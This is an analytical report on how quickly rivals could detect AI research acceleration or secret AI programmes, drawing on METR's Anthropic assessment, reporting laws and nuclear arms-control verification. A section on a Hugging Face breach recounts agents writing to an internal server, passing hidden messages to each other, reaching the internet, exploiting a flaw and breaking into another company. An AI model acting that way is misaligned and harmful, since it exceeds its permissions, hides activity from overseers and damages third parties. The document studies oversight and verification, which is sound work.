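An outsider with access to company data can avoid some of these problems. The best test of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

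METR also saw scores for models Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the date each model became available to most employees was useful too. With those dates, METR could place released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models scored on different tests can be compared on one scale. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

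With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimated that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast afterward as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

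A speed-up range of 1.1 to 2.9 is very wide for a conditional commitment. If a six-month lead is decisive and a rival keeps moving at the old pace, the rival has five years before the lead becomes decisive at a speed-up of 1.1, and just over three months at 2.9. Even with a cooperative host, METR's team could not rule out either figure from benchmark data alone. The team also drew on evidence the public can't see, and most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result).

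The figure of 1.9 warrants caution because the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later rise.

Without the unreleased models, however, an outsider would have had much weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Mythos was a one-time jump and the underlying pace had not changed. That claim fails once the internal models are included, and the earlier estimate of 1.7 rises to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches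 the data quite well, and this reading still includes a lasting acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If a commitment is triggered by automated AI research, someone has to establish what caused a speed-up as well as how large it is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's tentative guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

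METR also found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" there. AI was mostly helping people do more. One researcher said that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff gave an average estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how that could be consistent with a company moving only twice as fast. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double its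 pace. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights those two equally, labour must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate also has wide uncertainty. Even so, the calculation shows how a leak could mislead a rival. A rival who heard the figure of 12 from a departing employee and took it for the speed of the whole company would be wrong by a factor of six. In the spring, outsiders had already struggled with a claim that Mythos made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the claim meant and thought a literal fourfold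 acceleration of their labour very unlikely.

### When the evaluators knew, and when rivals could

Alongside the assessment, METR published its shorter *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's 15 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July.

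METR's team arrived after 28 days, spent 78 days inside and published 7 days after leaving, for a total of 113 days. A permanent embedded evaluator would already be there on the first day, but would still need time to analyse the data and clear the findings for release. If Anthropic had been a defector with a speed-up of 2, it would have gained 3.7 months of ordinary progress on a rival working at normal speed in those 113 days. At a speed-up of 3, it would have gained more than seven months, and the report would have come too late if a six-month lead is decisive.

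The comparison is a little unfair to METR, whose job was to assess carefully, not to raise an alarm. But its other work this year took about as long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed a period that ended on 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days later.

Anthropic itself knew more before METR arrived. On 14 August it published its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published that day, the public message was that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated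 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. As Brinsa recounts, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Neither version was false, but the public one would have reassured a rival whose trigger was a doubling. The rival would then have waited 83 days for METR's correction.

Rivals did get a strong hint on 12 September, 59 days after 15 July and 54 days before METR's findings, when Amodei wrote in an essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Mowshowitz has little patience with people who were surprised by the November report, because insiders had been saying much the same for months. He has a point about people who follow AI out of ordinary curiosity, but a government or a board deciding whether to abandon an agreement needs more evidence than a chief executive's remark, particularly when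 that executive is also arguing for a policy.

The conclusion that finally reached rivals lacked most of its supporting evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence its team found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival could use much the same information to estimate how long it had left to respond. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions for that reason while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check.

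Evidence strong enough to prove that a company has found a faster way to do research may also let others copy the method. An agreement could require the company to give the full evidence to a neutral body, but rivals would then have to trust that body's judgement, as readers of METR's report already have to trust METR's.

METR disclosed limits on its independence. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

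The terms had been stricter before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it didn't veto or redact anything. If a company can block publication, an evaluator's silence gives rivals little reassurance.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The lack of such reports was reasonable evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, a released model that many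 people had tried, but it would be no reason to trust a company that kept its best model to itself.

Even with METR's findings, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that it already had. Agreement should have been relatively easy, because the threshold was Anthropic's own and nobody was accusing it of cheating.

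### Reporting duties

A law could shorten this delay by requiring companies to report an acceleration. The main rules in California, New York and the European Union have short deadlines, but those deadlines start from events other than an acceleration.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, incidents | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
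| California's SB 53, internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act | A model reaches a set amount of training compute | Two weeks |

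SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The incidents these rules cover are events such as serious injuries, the theft of a model or a loss of control. A speed-up alone, such as a research team getting twice as much done in a month, would not trigger any of those reporting deadlines.

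SB 53's rule on internal use comes closest. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that thought its acceleration was dangerous ought to mention it there. But the duty concerns risk, not pace, and Anthropic judged the risk from automated research low in the same month as its private estimate of nearly two. The office also has no duty to pass the summaries on to rivals.

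The EU's compute threshold would miss the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic, because the threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 can give rivals timely warning only to the extent that it requires companies to disclose a change of pace by a fixed date.

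Much of what outsiders learned about Anthropic therefore came from voluntary disclosure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to. The stock market filing was a partial exception, since a company selling shares has to tell investors about important risks, but it helped only because Anthropic happened to go public in the same month.

Adding speed to the list of reportable events would require a definition. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. If the law set the line at two, a company might have a lot of room to dispute whether it had crossed it, given METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. Companies would find it harder to evade a duty to report raw measurements every month, such as internal benchmark scores and the date staff first used each model, because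 they would not first have to decide whether they had accelerated.

### The dates of the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face was a definite event with an outside victim, and a company eventually published a detailed account of it. A speed-up inside a company has none of these features. The dates come from Willison and PYMNTS.

- 8 May. An agent, a model working through a task by itself, discovers that it can write files to an internal software server at OpenAI. Other agents later use the server to leave each other messages.
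- 26 May. Agents use the server to gain indirect access to the internet.
- 26 June. They exploit a previously unknown flaw and can now run commands on the server.
- 4 July. Their activity overloads the server. OpenAI revokes the stolen credentials, deletes the messages and repairs the flaw.
- Mid-July. Hugging Face reports a breach of its systems, which agents had reached through a separate flaw.
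- 21 July. OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- 5 August. OpenAI presents a dated account at a security conference.

The public learned of the problem 56 days after the agents first reached the internet, and learned the full sequence of events 15 days later. OpenAI does not appear to have intervened during the first 39 days, until the server failed. A reporting deadline, even one of 72 hours, would not have shortened that period, because it starts only when a company discovers or recognises an incident, which can be months after the incident begins.

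OpenAI then learned from a conversation with Hugging Face that it was the attacker in the break-in. Its investigators had found credentials that the agents had used and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

The admission came about a week after Hugging Face reported the breach. That was quick compared with METR's 113 days, partly because Hugging Face, as the victim, had a damaged system to investigate and strong reason to publicise what it found. When B speeds up its research, A has no such damage to investigate.

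## How quickly did past arms agreements detect violations?

A state that takes uranium out of its nuclear power programme to make a bomb leaves no damaged system to alert others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, therefore schedules inspections rather than waiting for someone to report a problem. It decides how often to inspect by estimating how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into bomb parts.

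### How inspectors set a deadline

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines three relevant terms. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal components of a weapon. Detection time is how long inspectors have to notice a step towards a weapon, for example the time from the diversion of the material to the end of the process. Detection time is a deadline, whereas detection lag is how long detection actually takes.

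The current figures depend on the material and its form. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| HEU metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU in compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
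| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Uranium-233, a rarer weapons material, has the same significant quantity and conversion times as plutonium.

The conversion times assume that the cheating state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. Both choices shorten the estimates, so inspectors have to come more often.

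In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within one month. That is slow compared with the conversion time for HEU metal in the table. A state that removed HEU metal the day after an inspection could have finished components weeks before the inspectors came back. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly equal conversion time. Under the timing test, even meeting that standard would use up the whole breakout time on detection and leave none for the response.

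The standard is less risky than it sounds, because the state still has to assemble and deliver its bomb, and a single bomb rarely gives it a decisive lead. Inspections also reduce the risk by deterring states that fear early detection, although the IAEA concedes that nobody can really quantify this effect.

Frequent visits guard against a state taking a whole significant quantity at once. A state could also take a little at a time, so inspectors check whether all the material in a plant is accounted for over a longer period.

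### The Iran breakout calculation

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the JCPOA) tried to lengthen the breakout time itself. Nuclear analysts define breakout time more narrowly than this subject otherwise requires, as the time a state needs to produce enough weapon-grade uranium (about 90% uranium-235) for one bomb, whether or not one bomb would be decisive.

JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, lists four factors that determine nuclear breakout time: the size of the uranium stockpile, how enriched it already is, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and analysts measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The Washington Institute, another think tank, estimates that one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU if the state starts from natural uranium, which is only 0.7% uranium-235. Before the agreement,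 Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1, and each delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher figure,

nuclear breakout time = 5,000 / (9,000 × 1) = 0.56 years, or 6.7 months.

At the lower figure it would be 8.9 months.

Iran also had a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%. On the way to 90%, centrifuges have already removed about four-fifths of the unwanted atoms by the time uranium reaches 3.5%, so starting from that stock would have cut the time to three months. The Washington Institute estimates that the time would have fallen to four to six weeks if Iran had also switched on another 9,000 idle IR-1s.

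Other analysts reached different estimates of Iran's breakout time by making different assumptions about its centrifuges. The Belfer Center at Harvard estimated four to five months if Iran used the centrifuges then running plus 1,000 of a newer model, and three months or less if it used every centrifuge it had installed. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that such estimates often assume the worst case.

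American negotiators had instructions to push Iran's nuclear breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could then calculate limits from that target. Under the resulting centrifuge limits, listed in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. At 1 separative work unit (SWU) per machine per year, those 5,060 centrifuges do about one bomb's worth of enrichment in a year.

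That only works if Iran has to start from nearly natural uranium, so the agreement also had to shrink its enriched stockpile. Iran cut its stock of uranium enriched to 3.67% from 7,154 kg to 300 kg and gave up all 196 kg of its 19.75% material. The Washington Institute estimates that a bomb takes about 1,750 kg of uranium at a similar enrichment level to the remaining stock, so Iran kept about a sixth of what it would need.

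The factors trade off against one another, so a deal could have let Iran keep more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges and still given the same breakout time. A loophole in one limit also weakens the others. The Belfer Center warned that Iran could keep surplus uranium abroad without giving up ownership, and that the surplus would shorten the one-year breakout time. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* projected that breakout time would decline after ten years, when the restrictions on advanced centrifuges eased.

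JINSA thinks a breakout time below two months might be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond effectively. For example, if inspections are monthly and detection takes the full month, a two-month breakout leaves one month to respond, while a one-year breakout leaves eleven.

### What inspectors lost

The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then started up more centrifuges and enriched its uranium beyond the 3.67% limit. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Iran had undone most of what the negotiators had gained less than two years after the US withdrawal.

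The inspectors could still follow the uranium, but they gradually lost track of the equipment. In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that it had been unable to carry out its monitoring under the agreement for more than four years. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the agency had installed for the agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, key centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this knowledge can't be restored. Inspectors who return can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they can't establish how many it made during the gap.

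Inspectors also lost track of Iran's uranium in June 2025. On 12 June, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026).

Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also hadn't been able to check Iran's last known stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which, under its guidelines, it should verify every month (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives both figures).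 That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Iran says that monitoring talks can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at the agency's November board meeting. The breakout calculation is no longer useful because nobody outside Iran knows how much enriched uranium or how many centrifuges it has. The military response to Iran's programme also ended most of the inspections that would have shown whether the response had worked.

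### How long violations took to establish

The Soviet SS-23 missiles are the best-dated case of ordinary cheating, if it was cheating. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles. Before the treaty took effect in June 1988, the Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. According to the physicist Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the US government first reported on the question in February 1991, and that September it told Congress that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the treaty's elimination rules.

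The United States took more than a year and a half to find out about the missiles, and about another year to publish a first assessment. Throughout that time it had a permanent inspection team at a Soviet missile factory, but that was the wrong place to look for them. It had also never asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because it didn't want to discuss the Pershing missiles it operated jointly with West Germany.

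The inquiry into Iran's undeclared nuclear work took much longer. The IAEA's first investigation ran from 2002 to 2015, and a new one began in 2019, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The agency eventually had clear evidence that Iran had used or stored nuclear material at four undeclared sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. In June 2025, six years after the second investigation began, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. It was the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira (2026), *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The work itself predated the second investigation, and the agency found no evidence of a current secret programme.

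Lags like these give governments a reason to accuse sooner, but the United States did that over Soviet nuclear tests and was wrong. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the size of underground tests, and American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shock waves. The same explosion produces a stronger signal in some types of rock than in others, so they had to correct for the difference between the Soviet and American test sites. In 1987, three government agencies thought the Soviets had probably broken the limit and three disagreed, and President Reagan sided with those that suspected a violation.

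The correction turned out to be much too small. American measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped settle the matter, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who had been the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, believes the accusation was partly a way to resist pressure for a complete test ban. The false charge stood for about three years, about two of them after better data became available.

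Some violations went unresolved even after they were detected. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the treaty limiting missile defences, and American officials knew it. In negotiating instructions that refer to the 1988 Moscow summit, held by the Reagan Library, the United States still described the radar as an unresolved issue and demanded that the Soviets dismantle it. The United States could safely keep arguing because, as Hafemeister says, the radar had no militarily significant ability to help shoot down American missiles.

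The Soviet biological weapons programme was a far more serious violation, and much easier to hide. The convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975. Seventeen years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (September 1992) still described Russia's programme as "former-and perhaps continuing".

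### The START assessment

In 1989, two committees of Congress asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, how the United States could monitor START, the planned treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The office's report, *Verification Technologies* (1990), treats collecting evidence as only one part of the job. Someone must then judge whether the evidence shows a violation, an ambiguity or nothing wrong. The government must also decide how to respond, and the right response to a suspicion may differ from the right response to a confirmed breach. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had made much the same distinction, using "monitoring" for collecting data and "verification" for the judgement and decisions that follow.

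The assessment reports broad agreement in Washington that the United States should at least be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to correct for it. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, had set a slightly stricter standard at the INF Treaty hearings, where he said the response should deny the violator any benefit. Both standards allow small violations to go undetected for a long time.

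The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the cheating scenarios they reviewed would make little military difference, but they declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The Senate committee would have preferred them to set that threshold, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. The threshold mattered because American intelligence could count deployed missiles in silos with "virtual certainty", but its ability to count mobile missiles in storage was questionable. The director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures, and was confident only that the Soviets had not hidden several hundred missiles or more.

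Officials accepted that uncertainty partly because both sides would keep thousands of warheads. *Verifying START*, an article from the Arms Control Association, argues that with such large forces only large-scale cheating would have mattered, and that it would have been easy to detect. The Senate committee was more cautious. It was confident largely because the Soviet threat had collapsed, and it would have worried much more about the same monitoring gaps if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive.

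The United States could also prepare countermeasures before it detected a violation. The assessment suggests continuing research on weapons that could offset a Soviet breakout, keeping factories able to build more weapons than the treaty allowed, and deploying mobile missiles that would survive a first strike. These measures partly answer the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 question about what happens after detection. Keeping the factories ready shortens the response delay, and survivable missiles reduce what a violator can gain.

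These precautions can look like preparation for cheating, though. The assessment points out that START probably wouldn't limit the production of some missiles for storage, and that either side could use such a stockpile for a sudden breakout. Similarly, an AI company that keeps its chips and research staff ready to respond quickly if a rival defects can also use them to defect quickly itself.

### From uranium to AI research

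The detection lags under past arms agreements would be far too long for a fast AI breakout. The first official report on the SS-23s came 32 months after the INF Treaty took effect. In the earlier example, Company B worked at three times the ordinary pace and needed only three months to gain a decisive lead. The United States could tolerate the delay over the SS-23s because 72 missiles didn't change the military balance or help the Soviet Union build more missiles faster.

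The Iran agreement is a more useful precedent because its negotiators chose a breakout time and then worked out which limits would produce it. AI negotiators could try the same. Chips would take the place of centrifuges, since inspectors can count both, and B's best existing model would replace the partly enriched uranium, since it reflects how much of the work B has already done.

Efficiency is harder to estimate for AI chips than it was for Iran's centrifuges. An IR-1 centrifuge delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, so uncertainty about its performance changed the estimated nuclear breakout time by a third. To do much better, Iran had to build and install different machines, whereas B can raise the output of its existing chips with a better training method, which leaves no new equipment for an inspector to find. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up changes the estimated AI breakout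 time by a factor of 19.

AI research progress also has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material. For uranium-235 that threshold is 25 kilograms in every country, and an inspector can weigh a sample and send it to a laboratory. A benchmark score is more like the shock wave from a Soviet nuclear test, because interpreting it requires a correction that the two sides may dispute. American scientists eventually settled their dispute over the Soviet tests by taking measurements at the test site. The equivalent for AI would be to run agreed tests on B's unreleased models inside B's facilities, although B could still withhold its best model.

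Uranium is also easier to remove than knowledge. Iran could send most of its stock abroad, and it then had to enrich more to rebuild it. B can't hand over a research idea, because its staff would still know it. It could delete a model, but inspectors would have to be sure that no copy remained. If A discovers B's breakout after six months, stopping B's work may therefore leave much of B's lead in place. An agreement that aims to deny B any benefit, as Nitze wanted, would have to ensure that A detects the breakout before B learns much from it, or let A catch up afterwards.

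## How long would a state's secret AI programme stay hidden?

Suppose now that A and B are countries that have agreed to stop making frontier models more capable. B could cheat in two ways. It could put undeclared chips in a building that A doesn't know about, or it could do forbidden research on chips that A has already counted, in data centres that A knows about.

A hidden site leaves physical traces, because someone has to buy the chips, prepare the building and supply the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 100,000 American homes. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.) Hidden research in a known data centre may leave no such traces, because the operator can switch chips from serving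 customers to running AI systems that do research, in the same building and with similar power use.

B can also advance faster in its known data centres, because it has more chips there. Cotra's simple model of AI research gives equal weight to labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose B would advance at three times the ordinary pace with all its chips, and a hidden site would have a tenth of them.

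| Where B works | B's pace | Time to gain six months on a paused rival |
|---|---|---|
| Known data centres, all chips | 3 | 2 months |
| Hidden site, same labour | 0.95 | 6.3 months |
| Hidden site, a tenth of the labour too | 0.3 | 20 months |

The last row applies if AI systems do the research, since they have to run on the same few chips. In both hidden-site cases, B would progress more slowly than a rival working at the ordinary pace. A therefore has more time to detect the kind of cheating that leaves more traces, at least until B's hidden project discovers much better methods.

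### What each channel could reveal

A has several ways to look for either kind of cheating. The timings below are rough estimates based on how each method works, not measured detection lags.

| Channel | What it observes | How often | Earliest finding | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | Every few days or weeks | Months, possibly before the site opens | Yes |
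| Power monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Continuously, with access to grid data | Weeks after the chips start work | Research stage |
| Chip accounting | Production, sales and declared locations | At each shipment or audit | Months | Partly |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips, staff and equipment on site | Weekly, monthly or permanently, as agreed | The next visit | Yes, if B consents |
| Records of computing use | Which jobs ran on which chips | Continuously or by sampling | Days or weeks | Needs development |
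| Human sources | Purpose and plans | Irregularly | At once if a source is in place, otherwise unpredictable | Yes |
| Cyber intelligence | Messages, code and models | While access lasts | Days after getting in | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff have seen | Rarely | Unpredictable | Partly |

Satellite images are the only channel likely to warn A before B finishes building a site. If construction takes nine months and A notices it after three, A has six months' warning. Private analysts already map some sites. The Washington Times (2025) describes a report by Strider, an intelligence company, and the think tank SCSP that listed the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres. An intelligence agency presumably knows of more, but nobody can tell from a list how many sites its compilers missed.

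The agreement's rules determine what A can conclude from a picture. If they allow undeclared data centres, A still has to find out what a new one is for. If they require B to declare every large site, an undeclared one is a violation whatever runs inside it, so A can skip most of the interpretation that took a month in the first example.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though nobody could rule one out with full confidence. A state can detect more if it is allowed to fly over its rival's territory, and more still if the rival's electricity companies cooperate. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

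### Counting chips

A can also start from the chips, since only a few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

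*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the slowdown deal that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States and China, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips with help from the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. The two estimates differ partly because the first relies on public information and the second assumes that governments can see the companies' records. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show which building it is in.

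A hidden programme could be using at most the million missing chips, and some of those have probably failed or are waiting in warehouses. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,300 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so it is hard to imagine a single site of that size staying secret.

Accounting for chips can be slow. Allen, a policy analyst, told a US House committee that industry sources reported large-scale smuggling of H100s into China by early 2024. Journalists documented it in mid-2024, when members of eight smuggling networks gave them evidence of deals worth more than $100 million per network. There is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, so it took between a few months and about nine months to become public. The networks kept operating after the story was published.

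A state's own efforts can stay out of the news for longer. China's spy agency runs a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced AI chips, according to a Romanian report of a New York Times investigation (Ilie, 2026, *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*). The campaign began several years before the details became public in November. American intelligence may have known much earlier, so those years are only an upper limit on the US government's detection lag.

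Legal sales also create a gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the United States will struggle to audit and enforce its licence terms for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, once the chips are in China. A would know that the chips exist and roughly who bought them, but not what they were being used for.

### Looking inside a known data centre

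Counting chips does not help detect research hidden in a declared data centre, because all the chips are where they should be. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside company staff, question them and examine the hardware. AI agents would help the inspectors search company data for possible violations. The article compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to a plane taking off without the air-traffic controller noticing.

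The comparison suits a large training run, which occupies many chips for weeks. Automated research could consist of many small experiments, which would be harder to detect. But inspectors would have an easier question to answer than METR's team had at Anthropic. An inspector who only has to establish that B is doing forbidden research may need just one message ordering it.

B also has to let the inspectors in. Commenting on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that national security officials would resist giving up control. The reply was that A could track chips closely enough to be sure no classified site had a significant number, and could punish B for refusing access to sites it knew about. Chip tracking would be enough for small military laboratories, but if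 A knew about a large classified data centre and couldn't enter it, A would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

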